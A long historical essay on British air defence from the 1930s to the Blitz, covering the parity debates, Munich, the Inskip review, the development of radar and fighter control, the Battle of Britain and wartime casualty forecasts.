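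Some schemes relied more on commerce than force. A committee whose secretary was the editor Jonathan Griffin designed a company called World Airways, which would own every aircraft and aerodrome and sell its shares through post offices. It could not insure its property against war, so ordinary shareholders everywhere would lose money if war broke out. H. G. Wells went furthest, though in a novel, *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933). After a catastrophic war destroys the old order, airmen rebuild civilisation by taking charge of transport. Their organisation grows into a benevolent but authoritarian Air Dictatorship, which rules the world because nobody else may fly.

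J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, argued that no nation would let the League decide between war and peace on its behalf, so a federation of Europe would have to come before the air force. This objection defeated the practical schemes, but Wells answered it by imagining a war that destroyed the nations first. Helena Swanwick, a pacifist, used the fear of bombers to argue against the plan. She said a knock-out blow would come without warning, so the League's force might arrive only in time to devastate the guilty country. An aggressor who expected the League to rule against it might also attack sooner. The communist Tom Wintringham doubted that the air police would be kindly, a belief he thought came naturally to people in pleasant suburbs.

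Holman attributes the movement to liberal faith in international law and the theory of the knock-out blow, both of which came out of the First World War, and finds that its popularity rose and fell with them. Waqar Zaidi, a historian of technology, thinks fear explains only part of it. He argues in the summary of his chapter on the 1930s (Zaidi 2021, *The Shape of Things to Come*) that the schemes also expressed a national enthusiasm for aviation and confidence in British air power and science. World Airways supports his view, since people who only feared aircraft are unlikely to have designed a global airline. But fear explains why the plans had to be so drastic. If the threat had been weaker, a treaty might have been enough even if some countries broke it.

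The idea outlasted the League, and Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* follows it past August 1945, when internationalists turned from aircraft to atomic energy. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021), a short account of the same research, notes that Article 45 of the United Nations Charter provided for an air force to enforce peace, though nobody ever formed one. Charlton had given up on achieving the idea in the short term by 1938. After Munich he wrote that there was no time left to educate opinion and that Britain had to rearm.

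### Parity

Baldwin promised in March 1934 that Britain would not be inferior in the air to any country within striking distance. A committee of service chiefs and senior officials had just asked for about £71 million over five years to repair the country's defences, roughly half of it for the army. Ministers cut the total by about a third and the army's share by about half. They chose a larger air force than the committee had suggested, hoping it would deter Germany and reassure the public. *Disarmament and Rearmament* observes that the fear of a knock-out blow was based more on speculation than on evidence that Germany was planning one.

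Churchill made the best case for spending more on 28 November 1934. He rejected the sweeping claims of the keenest airmen, but complained that calling the problem insoluble discouraged sensible precautions. He expected a week or ten days of intensive bombing to kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 Londoners, about what the Air Staff's old rule gives for 100 tons a day over a week, and to drive three or four million people into the countryside. Until scientists found something better, he said, the only large-scale defence was the certainty that Britain could do equal damage in return. He reasoned that neither side would start bombing if it could gain nothing by it. He admitted that he could not prove this in theory, but thought £50 million or £100 million a cheap premium for such insurance.

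Unlike Baldwin in 1932, Churchill accepted that a defence might yet be found, and asked for the strongest possible scientific committee to look for one. His argument for bombers depended on matching Germany, not on interception remaining impossible, so the debate turned to counting aircraft.

| Date | Churchill | Baldwin |
|---|---|---|
| November 1934 | Germany is rapidly approaching equality | Germany has less than half of Britain's strength in Europe |
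| November 1935 | Germany will be at least as strong | Britain will lead by nearly 50% in Europe |
| End of 1936 | Germany will be nearly 50% stronger | No clear forecast |
| 1937 | Germany will be nearly twice as strong | No forecast |

Baldwin was right about the first line. He put Germany's total at between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft. German records show that by the end of 1934 the future Luftwaffe had 22 squadrons on paper, with 146 aircraft. It had 565 aircraft of first-line types in all, but many lacked engines or other parts.

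Much of the confusion came from counting aircraft in different ways. First-line strength is the number of aircraft in formed squadrons, excluding reserves and trainers. The RAF had a first line of 880, with 560 in Britain, but it owned at least 3,000 operational aircraft by March 1935. Germany cannot have had more than 1,000. Comparing the whole German stock with the British first line could make the two forces look equal.

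In March 1935 Hitler told two British ministers, Sir John Simon and Anthony Eden, that his air force had already caught up with Britain's. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'* suggests that he was either lying or mixing up the two measures. Secret information that the Air Ministry trusted flatly contradicted him, and German officials at first denied that he could have said it. When the British pressed for an explanation, the Germans settled on a figure of 800 to 850 aircraft.

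The Air Staff maintained, correctly, that the RAF was still considerably stronger than the German air force, but the Cabinet believed Hitler. Churchill's confident predictions and the confusion over Baldwin's had already weakened its faith in the Air Staff's sources. Preferring alarming evidence to reassuring evidence is one of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation, but here the exaggeration came from Hitler, who had good reason to look stronger than he was, rather than from the people usually suspected of it. The airmen stood to gain most from a scare, yet they were calmer than the Cabinet. They wanted until March 1939 to complete the next expansion because they feared that rushing it would fill the squadrons with novices and outdated aircraft.

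On 22 May 1935 Baldwin told the Commons that his estimate of future German strength had been "completely wrong". According to Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935), he said his only facts came from Hitler himself. Hitler's stated goal was parity with France, so Baldwin made it Britain's target too to match the French first line, which he put, with some guesswork, at about 1,500 aircraft. Time's *After Christ Crucified* (1935) reported that the air minister set March 1937 as the date for reaching that number, starting from 580 aircraft at home.

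The admission earned Baldwin a reputation for candour, but he had less to confess than he claimed. His forecast that Britain would lead in November 1935 had depended on Germany not speeding up its programme, which it then did. He could instead have confessed to telling the House in November 1934 that the government would never accept inferiority, although in July he had signed a document with an appendix showing that later German expansion would wipe out Britain's lead.

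Churchill was right that the German air force would outgrow Britain's, but he expected it to happen too soon. In May 1935 he predicted that the German air force would be three to four times as strong as Britain's by the end of the year. When war began in September 1939, Germany had 3,609 first-line aircraft to Britain's 1,476, about two and a half times as many.

### Bombers for the shop window

The alarm of 1935 led officials to replace the 1934 plan, Scheme A, with Scheme C, which called for a bigger air force with a smaller proportion of fighters.

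| Plan for the home force | Bombers | Fighters | Fighters as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 squadrons (1923) | 394 | 204 | 34% |
| Scheme A (1934) | 500 | 336 | 40% |
| Scheme C (1935) | 840 | 420 | 33% |

If Britain meant to deter Germany by threatening equal damage, its bombers had to be able to inflict it, and most of those in Scheme C could not. Of the 70 bomber squadrons, 30 would fly light bombers that could reach worthwhile targets in Germany only from bases on the Continent. Another 20 could reach the Ruhr but not Berlin, and no satisfactory aircraft yet existed for 18 more. Scheme A had set aside only £1.2 million over five years for reserves, and Scheme C did little better, so losses in heavy fighting would soon have worn the squadrons down.

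Ministers were counting on Germany to look only at the number of aircraft. Some evidence suggests that the Germans saw Scheme C as partly a bluff and partly a way to calm the British public. German rearmament accelerated. Churchill's theory of deterrence never had a fair test in these years, because Britain bought a force that looked capable of retaliation before it had the means to retaliate.

The next plan, which the Cabinet approved in February 1936, was more serious. It provided £50 million for reserves, replaced light bombers with medium ones, and brought in car manufacturers to build aircraft and engines in new "shadow" factories. Ground defences lagged behind. A full scheme called for 456 guns and 2,160 searchlights, but in 1935 the government had authorised only 136 guns and 1,008 searchlights, for completion by 1940. Scientists had meanwhile begun secret work on radar, but few of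 the people arguing about parity knew about it.

### Munich

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, and Britain and France agreed at Munich to give it to him. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had told the Cabinet on 24 September, according to its minutes, that he had flown home up the Thames and imagined a German bomber following the same course. He had asked himself what protection Britain could give to the thousands of homes below, and concluded that it was in no position to fight a war now to prevent one later.

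It was reasonable to argue that if a war would open with heavy bombing, and Britain's defences were weak but improving, a year's delay might save many lives. This argument held even if bombing would not make London collapse, but it depended on Britain using the year better than Germany, which would also be rearming and would no longer face the Czech army.

It is much harder to show that Chamberlain would have fought if he had felt safe from bombers. The Chiefs of Staff had advised in March 1938 that Britain and its allies could do nothing to stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia, and a perfect air defence of London would not have changed that. France was reluctant to fight, and many people in Britain thought the Sudeten Germans had a case. Chamberlain had been seeking a settlement with Hitler since well before September. Fear of air attack probably strengthened a policy he already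 preferred and made it easier for doubtful colleagues to accept.

The Luftwaffe itself thought it could do far less. That same month General Hellmuth Felmy, whose command would have had to attack Britain, reported that a decisive air war against the country was out of the question with the means he had. Bombers flying from Germany would have had no fighter escort, because German single-engined fighters could not reach London and return. Felmy wanted bases in Belgium and the Netherlands before attempting a serious campaign. The Luftwaffe was also preparing many of its aircraft to support the army against the Czechs.

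Felmy's report shows that Germany could not have delivered a knock-out blow in 1938. It does not fully answer Chamberlain's question about homes, because a force too weak to defeat Britain might still have killed thousands of people there. But even without seeing any German papers, ministers could have learned from the geography that holding the Low Countries might keep German bombers at a distance. The committee of 1934 had wanted an army able to help do this, partly to ease the defence of London, but ministers then halved the army's money to pay for deterrence in the air.

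### The Inskip review

Nine months before Munich, the Cabinet had begun to move away from matching Germany bomber for bomber. The Treasury was worried about the cost of rearmament, and in June 1937 the government asked Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, to review it. Inskip submitted his main report, *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (1937), on 15 December. His *Further Report by the Minister for Co-ordination of Defence* records that the Cabinet approved it a week later.

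According to Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, the first priorities were protecting Britain from air attack and keeping its trade routes open, followed by defending the empire and, last, helping allies on the Continent. Inskip accepted the Treasury's view that a sound economy was "a fourth arm of defence". If Germany expected the fighting to drag on while the Royal Navy cut off its supplies, he reasoned, it might decide not to attack at all.

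That gave the RAF a different job. Inskip told the Air Ministry in December that it need not match the German air force in numbers and types of aircraft. Germany had to win quickly, so it would build for a knock-out blow. Britain could not deliver such a blow and did not need to, provided it survived Germany's. Fighters suited defence and cost far less than heavy bombers. Inskip could accept that some bombers would get through, as long as too few did to decide the war.

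The change was partial. The Cabinet rejected the Air Staff's next plan as too expensive, then approved it in the spring of 1938, after Germany occupied Austria. The programme that followed Munich favoured both fighters and heavy bombers. The War Office cut its anti-aircraft units by more than it cut the force it hoped to send to France, nearly the opposite of what Inskip had recommended. Monthly aircraft production rose from 158 in April 1938 to nearly 800 by the outbreak of war, about equal to Germany's.

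Historians disagree about whether the long-running fear of bombers weakened Britain or led it to arm in time. Sir Michael Howard complained that Inskip's report reduced an already limited commitment to France and Belgium to none at all. Peden concedes that the lack of an effective army handicapped British diplomacy in 1938 and 1939 and put off potential allies. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'* makes almost the opposite complaint, that the government was too slow to see how dangerous Germany was and put civilian comfort first until 1938. *Disarmament and Rearmament* is scathing about Schemes A and C but credits them with one "saving consequence": they made the Air Staff attend to fighters, guns and warning, because Britain had to survive the opening weeks of a war before its bombers could have an effect.

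These judgements conflict less than they seem to. British ministers worried too much about the first fortnight of a war and too little about the years of German preparation. Their fear of the first fortnight brought the RAF money that might have been spread more evenly across the services if they had worried more about German preparation. Whether a more even spread would have served Britain better depends on what its factories could have made. Peden argues that in the time available the army could have had more equipment only if the RAF had had less. On his account, Inskip's order of priorities at least left the government free to change its mind, and in February 1939 Chamberlain reluctantly agreed to equip the regular expeditionary force for war on the Continent. The force was still far from ready when the Germans attacked in 1940.

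## How radar made interception possible, 1934 to 1940

In 1932 nobody knew how to get enough warning of a fast bomber, and *Disarmament and Rearmament* concedes that Baldwin therefore "had reason on his side". Bombers had doubled in speed since 1918, so fighters had to take off while the bombers were still miles out to sea. Besides sound mirrors, officials considered devices to detect engine heat or the electrical effects of ignition systems, and found serious faults in all of them. The remaining option was constant patrols, for which the RAF had too few aircraft.

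### Rowe's warning

In October 1934 A. P. Rowe, assistant to the Air Ministry's director of research, went to see a sound mirror with Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, then in charge of the RAF's supply and research. According to Purbeck Radar, a website on radar history, a passing milk cart ruined the demonstration. Rowe then collected every file the ministry had on air defence. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* puts the total at 53, most of them about mirrors and barrage balloons. Rowe warned his director, H. E. Wimperis, that unless science found a new way to help, Britain was likely to lose any war that began within ten years.

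Wimperis proposed a committee of scientists to the air minister on 12 November. The committee first met on 28 January 1935, under the chemist Henry Tizard, and soon took his name.

Rowe may have made the ministry sound more ignorant than it was. Alexander points out that Tizard had visited the headquarters of Britain's air defences that same October to discuss "electrical" methods of warning, and that the physicist Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, had called for a similar committee in August. Air Marshal Robert Brooke-Popham was working out how to turn the defences to face Germany. He could deepen the fighter zone from 15 miles to 20, but he could not move it towards the coast unless someone detected the enemy over the sea. So several people already knew that Britain needed to detect bombers earlier, and Rowe's bluntness helped get a committee to look for a way to do it.

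### From a death ray to an echo

The committee's work began with a popular fantasy, a ray that could kill pilots or stop engines. Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, whether such a ray was possible, and Watson-Watt gave the calculation to his assistant, Arnold Wilkins.

A rough calculation shows why such a ray was impractical. To give a pilot a dangerous fever, it would have to warm about 70 kilograms of flesh by 4°C, which takes roughly a million joules. To do this in ten minutes, it would have to deliver about 1.6 kilowatts to his body. If the transmitter were three miles away and radiated equally in all directions, a pilot with one square metre of his body facing it would receive about one part in 290 million of its output, so it would need to radiate nearly 500 million kilowatts. Concentrating the beam a hundredfold would reduce this to 5 million kilowatts,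 but the BBC's powerful short-wave station at Daventry radiated only 10 kilowatts. The pilot would also have to stay within range for all ten minutes, in an aircraft that did nothing to shield him.

Purbeck Radar recounts that when Wilkins reported this result, he also proposed detecting aircraft by the radio waves they reflected, because Post Office engineers had noticed that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception. A receiver needs very little energy to register a signal, and Wilkins's second calculation was very encouraging after the hopeless result of the first.

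On 12 February 1935 Watson-Watt drafted a memorandum on the idea. UKSSDC's *1935* notes that it combined two existing lines of research, one on measuring the height of reflecting layers in the upper atmosphere and the other on finding the direction of thunderstorms. The first gave him a way to measure distance. A transmitter sends out a very short pulse, and the receiver times the echo. Radio waves travel at about 186,000 miles a second, so if the echo returns after t seconds, the distance in miles is

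R = 186,000 × t ÷ 2

An aircraft 100 miles away returns an echo after slightly more than a thousandth of a second. A cathode-ray tube can measure this interval, which is too short for a stopwatch. A spot of light sweeps across the screen, the echo makes a spike in its path, and the operator reads the distance from the spike's position.

Distance alone puts the aircraft somewhere on a circle around the station. Watson-Watt proposed fixing its position by measuring its distance from three places, since the three circles cross at one point. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, he also suggested using a cathode-ray direction-finder to find its direction from a single station. The instrument compares the signals from two aerials set at right angles. Each aerial responds most strongly to waves from one direction and hardly at all to waves from the side, so the ratio between the two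 signals gives the bearing. Comparing the signals from aerials at different heights gives the aircraft's angle above the horizon, and from that its height, though much less reliably.

The main difficulty was the weakness of the echo. A transmitter of power P spreads its energy over a sphere, and at distance R the area of that sphere is 4πR². The aircraft scatters back the energy that falls on an area σ, and this spreads over another sphere of the same size before it reaches a receiving aerial of area A. The power received is therefore

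P × σ × A ÷ (4πR²)²

The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an aircraft twice as far away returns an echo one-sixteenth as strong, and one ten times as far away returns an echo 10,000 times weaker. Doubling the range by raising transmitter power alone requires sixteen times as much power. A successful test at a few miles therefore did not guarantee useful warning at a hundred.

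### Daventry and the first stations

Officials were ready to spend £10,000 on the work, but Dowding wanted a demonstration first. On 26 February Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe set up a receiver in a Northamptonshire field, about six miles from the Daventry transmitter, while a Heyford bomber flew up and down the beam. The transmitter's direct signal would have drowned out any echo, so the team adjusted two aerials to cancel it while still picking up reflections from other directions, as Physics Today's *First field test of radar* (2015) describes. The trace on the cathode-ray tube moved when the bomber was eight miles away, according to the Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft*.

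The test proved that an aircraft reflected enough radio energy to detect, which was the proof Dowding had asked for. It did not measure distance, because the BBC station transmitted continuously and so provided no pulse to time. Its range of eight miles was also shorter than the best sound mirrors could achieve in good conditions. But engineers could expect to improve radio equipment a great deal. Sound mirrors would always be limited because sound takes nearly five seconds to travel a mile, and wind and local noise, such as passing milk carts, interfere with it.

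By July 1935 Watson-Watt's team could detect aircraft 40 miles away, and the government later authorised the first five stations of what became Chain Home, a line of tall masts along the coast. The research station at Bawdsey in Suffolk was working by August 1936. After Munich the RAF hurried to finish the chain by April 1939.

Dowding (1946), in *Battle of Britain Despatch*, wrote that the main radar stations stood about 30 miles apart and could usually detect aircraft at about 80 miles, or at nearly 200 in the best conditions. They could not detect anything below 1,000 feet, so the RAF added smaller stations that could. These had a range of about 30 miles and almost no ability to measure height. Both kinds faced only out to sea.

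### A time budget

A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers 20 miles in six minutes and 100 miles in thirty. To see whether that is enough, suppose that the defenders first detect a raid d miles from the place where they hope to meet it, and that it flies at v miles an hour. The reporting system takes r minutes to pass on the news, the pilots take s minutes to get off the ground, and the fighters take c minutes to climb. The time to spare is

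60 × d ÷ v − r − s − c

Cox's *No 11 Group Instructions to Controllers and Analysis* gives figures from 1940. A radar detection took about four minutes to appear as a mark on a controller's map. A Spitfire squadron took about 13 minutes to reach 20,000 feet and a Hurricane squadron about 16. Pilots at the highest state of alert, known as stand-by, could take off within two minutes.

| First detection, for a raid at 200 mph | Warning | Left after reporting and take-off | Spitfires at 20,000 feet | Hurricanes at 20,000 feet |
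|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 6 min | 0 min | 13 min late | 16 min late |
| 80 miles | 24 min | 18 min | 5 min early | 2 min early |
| 100 miles | 30 min | 24 min | 11 min early | 8 min early |

With 20 miles' warning, the raid arrives as the fighters leave the ground. Even an interceptor that could climb as fast as the Hawker Fury of 1931 would be more than seven minutes late. Radar changed the result far more than any likely improvement in engines could have. But the margin was thin, because a raid flying at 250 miles an hour covers 80 miles in about 19 minutes, which leaves the Spitfires almost no time to spare and makes the Hurricanes three minutes late.

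### Why detection was not enough

A raid flying at 200 miles an hour moves more than 13 miles in the four minutes it takes to report it. A pilot who flies to the reported position will miss the raid, so someone has to work out where it will be when he arrives and guide him there by radio.

Tizard saw this early, and in July 1936 he asked the RAF to find out how long fighters would take to intercept a bomber if they learned its approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. The trials began on 5 August at Biggin Hill, an airfield in Kent. Campbell describes them in detail in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, partly to win recognition for her father, Sholto Douglas, who arranged them for the Air Ministry.

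The geometry is easy when fighter and bomber fly at the same speed. The controller draws a line between them on a map and measures the angle between that line and the bomber's course. He then sends the fighter at the same angle from its own end of the line, so that the two courses form the equal sides of a triangle and the aircraft meet at its tip. If they start 30 miles apart and the angle is 30 degrees, each flies about 17 miles and they meet in just over five minutes. A faster fighter can use a smaller angle. If the bomber turns, the controller must draw a new triangle.

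In the first trials the bombers flew straight, at an agreed height, from a known starting point, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. Then the bomber crews began to change course at will, so the navigators on the ground had to keep working out new directions for the fighters, and some interceptions failed. The navigators improved with practice, and the organisers let the bombers change height and speed as well. By April 1937 the controllers had brought fighters to within three miles of a dodging bomber in 17 of 20 experiments.

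At three miles, a pilot had a fair chance of seeing a bomber in clear daylight, though not at night or in cloud. Bringing fighters that close also answered Baldwin's search argument. The RAF did this without radar because no station was available. The trials assumed that the defenders would have regular reports of the bomber's position and tested what they could do with them. The RAF had therefore begun to learn how to use the radar stations before they were ready.

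The trials also showed that controllers had to know where their own fighters were. Tizard noted in September 1936 that errors in a fighter's estimated position grew with time and with every turn. If a navigator misjudges the wind by 20 miles an hour, after ten minutes the fighter will be more than three miles from where he thinks it is. To let controllers track their fighters, a device called Pip-Squeak made each fighter's radio transmit automatically for fifteen seconds in every minute. Two or three ground stations took bearings on the signal and located the fighter at the point where the bearings crossed.

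Several radar stations might detect the same raid and report slightly different positions, making one formation look like three. From 1937 a group at Bawdsey worked with the RAF on a "filter room", where staff compared the reports, threw out false ones and combined the rest into a single track. According to Radar Pages, they tried sending the reports by machine, but the machine was so unreliable that they went back to the telephone. In November 1938 the filter room moved to Bentley Priory, the headquarters of Fighter Command, which Dowding had led since 1936.

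### One raid through the system

*The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991) includes a talk by the historian Derek Wood that follows a typical raid of 1940. A coastal station detected aircraft gathering over France and telephoned their distance, position and height to the filter room. The staff there gave the raid a number, which it kept while it was over Britain. Their hardest job was to decide whether the aircraft were hostile. Officers from the RAF's other commands helped because they knew where British bombers and patrols should be, and during 1940 many British aircraft were fitted with a device that gave their radar echo a distinctive shape.

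The cleaned-up track goes by telephone to three kinds of operations room at once. Fighter Command's room covers the whole country. Each group covers a region and decides which of its sectors will meet the raid and with how many squadrons. The sector controller sends the squadrons up and steers them by radio, using short code words such as "vector 230" for a course of 230 degrees. Only he speaks to the pilots. Their leader takes charge once he sees the enemy, and the controller takes over again to bring them home.

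Dowding divided the work this way because he thought headquarters could not direct every fight. The staff in each room marked raids on a large map with counters in three colours, one for each five-minute period. They removed the counters after fifteen minutes so that nobody sent fighters to an old position.

Once the raid crosses the coast, radar can no longer track it, so the Observer Corps follows it with binoculars, or by ear when there is cloud. Wood puts the Corps' strength at about 30,000 observers. Their reports go to the local sector and group first and headquarters last, the reverse of radar reports, because the nearest airfield may be the target and has the least time to react.

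Much of this was Ashmore's system of 1918, with radar extending its range some 80 miles out to sea. Historians who treat the defence of 1940 as a scientific miracle understate how much the RAF already had. But Alexander's emphasis on continuity can also go too far, because without radar's early warning the old organisation would have sent its fighters to places the bombers had just left.

### What Baldwin could not say

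The public knew almost nothing about this. On 4 March 1936, just over a year after the Daventry test, an MP named Watkins asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, whether any improvement in air defence had "falsified" his statement of 1932. According to Hansard, Baldwin replied that "valuable progress has been made" but that it would not be in the public interest to say how. When Emanuel Shinwell asked if he had changed his mind, Baldwin said the answer would need a speech. Watkins then asked about newspaper reports of an "invisible curtain" that would make air attacks on Britain impossible. Baldwin said he could not answer, and advised members to treat any statement about secret processes with great reserve.

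If he had said that the bomber might not always get through, Germany would have wondered why. But he also had reason to doubt the original claim, which made it hard to repeat. He said nothing, so people could go on quoting it.

He had no refutation to hide in March 1936, though. The first radar station was not yet working, and the Biggin Hill trials were five months away. The scientists could detect an aircraft, but nobody had shown that fighters could use the information. An honest answer to Watkins would have been that the claim might soon be false. Baldwin was also right about the "invisible curtain", since radar could not keep aircraft out by itself.

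By 1939 the government was keeping much more secret. *Retrenchment and Air Defence* judges that Britain entered the war with an air defence system potentially far better than any other country's, but that the public knew little of its merits and had heard a great deal about its failings. When the sirens sounded minutes after Chamberlain announced the war, many Londoners prepared to see their city destroyed, but the alarm had been caused by a harmless passenger plane. According to NZ Electronics' *Engineering Radar in the Second World War*, the government did not reveal radar's existence until June 1941, more than seven months after the Battle of Britain ended.

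Some of the pessimists were well informed. Churchill sat on the government's committee for air defence research and knew far more than journalists did, but he still complained that the committee's work would produce nothing "of any effective use in the next two years" (Churchill Archives Centre, *Document J*). He was annoyed that Lindemann, who favoured ideas such as aerial mines, had lost his place on Tizard's committee.

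The secrecy greatly benefited Britain because it also misled the Germans. Carter observes that the Luftwaffe's planners knew too little about how the RAF used radar to direct fighters to judge its importance, and thinks it wrong to blame planners for missing a defence that the other side has hidden. British writers who were still repeating Baldwin's phrase in 1938 should not be blamed either, because they could not have known it was out of date.

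### The Battle of Britain

After defeating France in June 1940, Germany had airfields just across the Channel. Its bombers could now reach southern England with fighter escorts. British planners had not expected this when they designed the system. The Luftwaffe set out to destroy Fighter Command so that a German army could cross the Channel. The Battle of Britain officially lasted from 10 July to 31 October.

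Radar in Kent gave Air Vice-Marshal Keith Park, who commanded the fighters in south-east England, about twenty minutes' warning of a raid gathering near Calais. Squadrons sent up in pairs could meet large formations on better terms, but they took 10 to 12% longer to get into position than single squadrons, and groups of three took 15 to 18% longer. For the slower Hurricanes, grouping three squadrons added nearly three minutes to the climb. Park seldom had that much time to spare, so he usually settled for pairs.

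The defenders did not stop every raid, and it is surprisingly hard to say what share they met. Dowding claimed only that the controllers managed interceptions on "a good percentage of occasions by day". The figures that do exist measure different things:

| Occasion | Radar in use? | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises, 1931 | No | Daylight raids on London that fighters met | 83% |
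| Biggin Hill, 1936 | No | Runs against a bomber on a straight course | 26 of 28 |
| Biggin Hill, to April 1937 | No | Fighters brought within three miles of a dodging bomber | 85% of 20 |
| 24 August 1940 | Yes | Squadrons that met a raid before it dropped its bombs | "disappointingly low", in Cox's words |
| Late October 1940 | Yes | Missions into Park's area by a large formation from Duxford that made contact | 1 of 10 |

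The 1931 fighters in the table had an easier task than those of 1940, so the figures do not show that radar made interception worse. The bombers of 1931 were slow and had no escorts, and the umpires did not require fighters to reach them before the bombs fell. The last two rows also show the radar system at its weakest. On 24 August cloud and poor sound reports sent squadrons to the wrong places, and by late October the Germans were sending over small, fast fighter-bombers at great height, which radar measured badly. It is fairer to compare how the old and new defences would have done against the bombers of 1940, and the time budget suggests that the old defences would have intercepted very few.

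In October 1940, Park had to keep squadrons in the air at set times to deal with German fighter-bombers, because radar no longer gave him enough warning. These patrols tired the pilots, wore out the aircraft and often met no enemy aircraft. Without radar, Fighter Command would have had to work like that from the start.

By the usual post-war count, the RAF lost 915 fighters during the battle and the Luftwaffe lost 1,733 aircraft of all types, though the RAF figure leaves out the bombers and patrol aircraft lost in the same months. Neither side knew the true figures at the time. Cox, in his introduction to Dowding's despatch, says the British overstated their successes by about a third between 8 August and 3 October, while in one week of August the Germans claimed four and a half times as many aircraft as the RAF had lost.

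The German error mattered more. By early September German commanders believed Fighter Command was almost finished, and on 7 September they shifted their attacks from its airfields to London. The defence was under real strain by then. Between 10 August and 7 September the stock of Hurricanes and Spitfires ready to issue to squadrons fell from 292 to 127, and trained pilots were scarcer than aircraft. But London lay farther inland, so Park could hold his squadrons back and gain a few minutes, and he no longer had to protect his airfields at the same time.

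The Luftwaffe also gave up too soon on attacking the radar stations, and the system worked in 1940 partly because the Germans did not understand it. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* quotes the Luftwaffe's commander, Hermann Göring, doubting on 15 August that there was any point in attacking the stations, since none of those attacked so far had been put out of action. In fact, the station at Ventnor, on the Isle of Wight, had been knocked out. After bombs badly damaged another, at Poling, the RAF had a mobile set transmitting from nearby woods within about a day and a half, and German listeners concluded that the chain was intact. Cox thinks systematic attacks on the stations would have seriously weakened the defence.

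German day bombers reached London and many other targets, but they could not keep coming without losses the Luftwaffe was unwilling to accept. It withdrew its Ju 87 dive-bombers from the main fighting on 18 August. Its fighters had to fly closer and closer to the bombers, and one British squadron leader, quoted in the version of Dowding's despatch in The Gazette, compared a raid to the view up the escalator at Piccadilly Circus. In September the German fighter force suffered casualties of nearly 25%. By October the Luftwaffe had stopped sending large bomber formations by day. Collier (1957), in *The Defense of the United Kingdom*, concludes that the defenders' victory left Hitler no choice about invasion.

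The defenders won this victory through the rate of losses they inflicted, as the 1928 exercises had suggested they might. Their success depended on pilots seeing the aircraft that controllers had sent them to intercept. Pilots usually could not see them after dark, and the Luftwaffe moved its main bombing effort to the night.

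## What bombing did and did not do, 1940 to 1945

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence estimated the cost of compensating civilians for death and injury from air attack. According to *The Expected Consequences*, the committee assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000, and put the cost at £120 million. At the Air Staff's old rate of 50 casualties per ton, causing 1.8 million casualties would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day.

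Germany's sustained bombing of Britain, which the British called the Blitz, began on 7 September 1940. For eight months, German aircraft bombed London and other cities, mostly at night.

### The dead and the homeless

Titmuss compares the forecast with the result in *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of his official history. He estimates that about 71,000 metric tons of bombs fell on the United Kingdom during the whole war and killed about 60,000 civilians. That is twice the forecast tonnage but a tenth of the forecast deaths.

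The planners expected 36,000 tons in two months, whereas the 71,000 tons fell over more than five years, so the larger total does not show that they had underrated the German bombers. About 57,000 tons had fallen by the end of 1941. Even if all of that had fallen during the eight months of the Blitz, the average would have been about 14,000 tons every sixty days.

| | Forecast for sixty days | Average sixty days of the Blitz | Forecast too high by a factor of |
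|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | 14,000 | 2.6 |
| Deaths per ton | 16.7 | 0.85 | 20 |
| Deaths | 600,000 | 12,000 | 50 |

The figures in the last column are the products of the earlier figures, with some rounding. The deaths per ton in the middle column are an average for the whole war, but the result looks about right, since *The Challenge of London's Homeless*, another chapter by Titmuss, gives 6,700 deaths for September 1940. The tonnage is less certain. German claims imply about 174,000 tons over the war. If they were true, the planners were nearly right about tonnage, and almost all of their error was in deaths per ton.

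Part of that error came from the number of casualties assumed per ton of bombs. In night raids on big cities, a ton of high explosive killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, or 15 to 20 casualties instead of the predicted 50. The later Spanish figures had given 17, so the government had a good forecast in its files before the war began.

The planners also assumed that every ton of bombs would land on a crowded district. In the London region in early 1941, there were about 20 casualties per ton where more than forty people lived on each acre, but 2.9 where fewer than five did, and many bombs fell on even emptier places. Shelters and evacuation also saved lives, so the forecast failed partly because the government had believed it and acted on it.

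Some of the gap depends on who counts as a casualty. The planners expected one death for every two people injured, but there was one for every 3.9. Titmuss's total of 295,000 dead and injured leaves out perhaps 50,000 people with trivial injuries, who treated themselves or saw their own doctors. It also leaves out deaths that bombing caused indirectly. In the early years of the war, accidents killed about 6,500 more children and old people in England and Wales than peacetime rates would suggest. Old people fell in the blackout, babies suffocated in crowded beds, and about 130 children drowned in water tanks meant for fighting fires. Counting all of these would narrow the gap only slightly.

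The planners underestimated the damage to buildings. A ton of high explosive on a built-up area destroyed ten houses, made another 25 uninhabitable for a time and slightly damaged 80 more. For every civilian killed, 35 lost the use of their homes, and about 2,250,000 people had lost the use of theirs by June 1941. The Ministry of Health had sent out a million burial forms in April 1939, but until February 1940 the Treasury would not let it lend blankets to the centres that would shelter the homeless. Wootton (1950) adds in *The War and the People* that hospitals had sent patients home untreated, some with tuberculosis, to clear beds for the expected wounded. The inflated forecast of deaths therefore did some harm by drawing attention and hospital beds away from people who needed them.

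### Morale

In October 1938 eighteen mental health experts told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Based on the government's casualty estimates, that meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. London's police commissioner wanted 17,000 regular troops to help control people fleeing the city. In May 1939, however, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona reported that he had seen no marked increase in acute mental illness during the Spanish Civil War.

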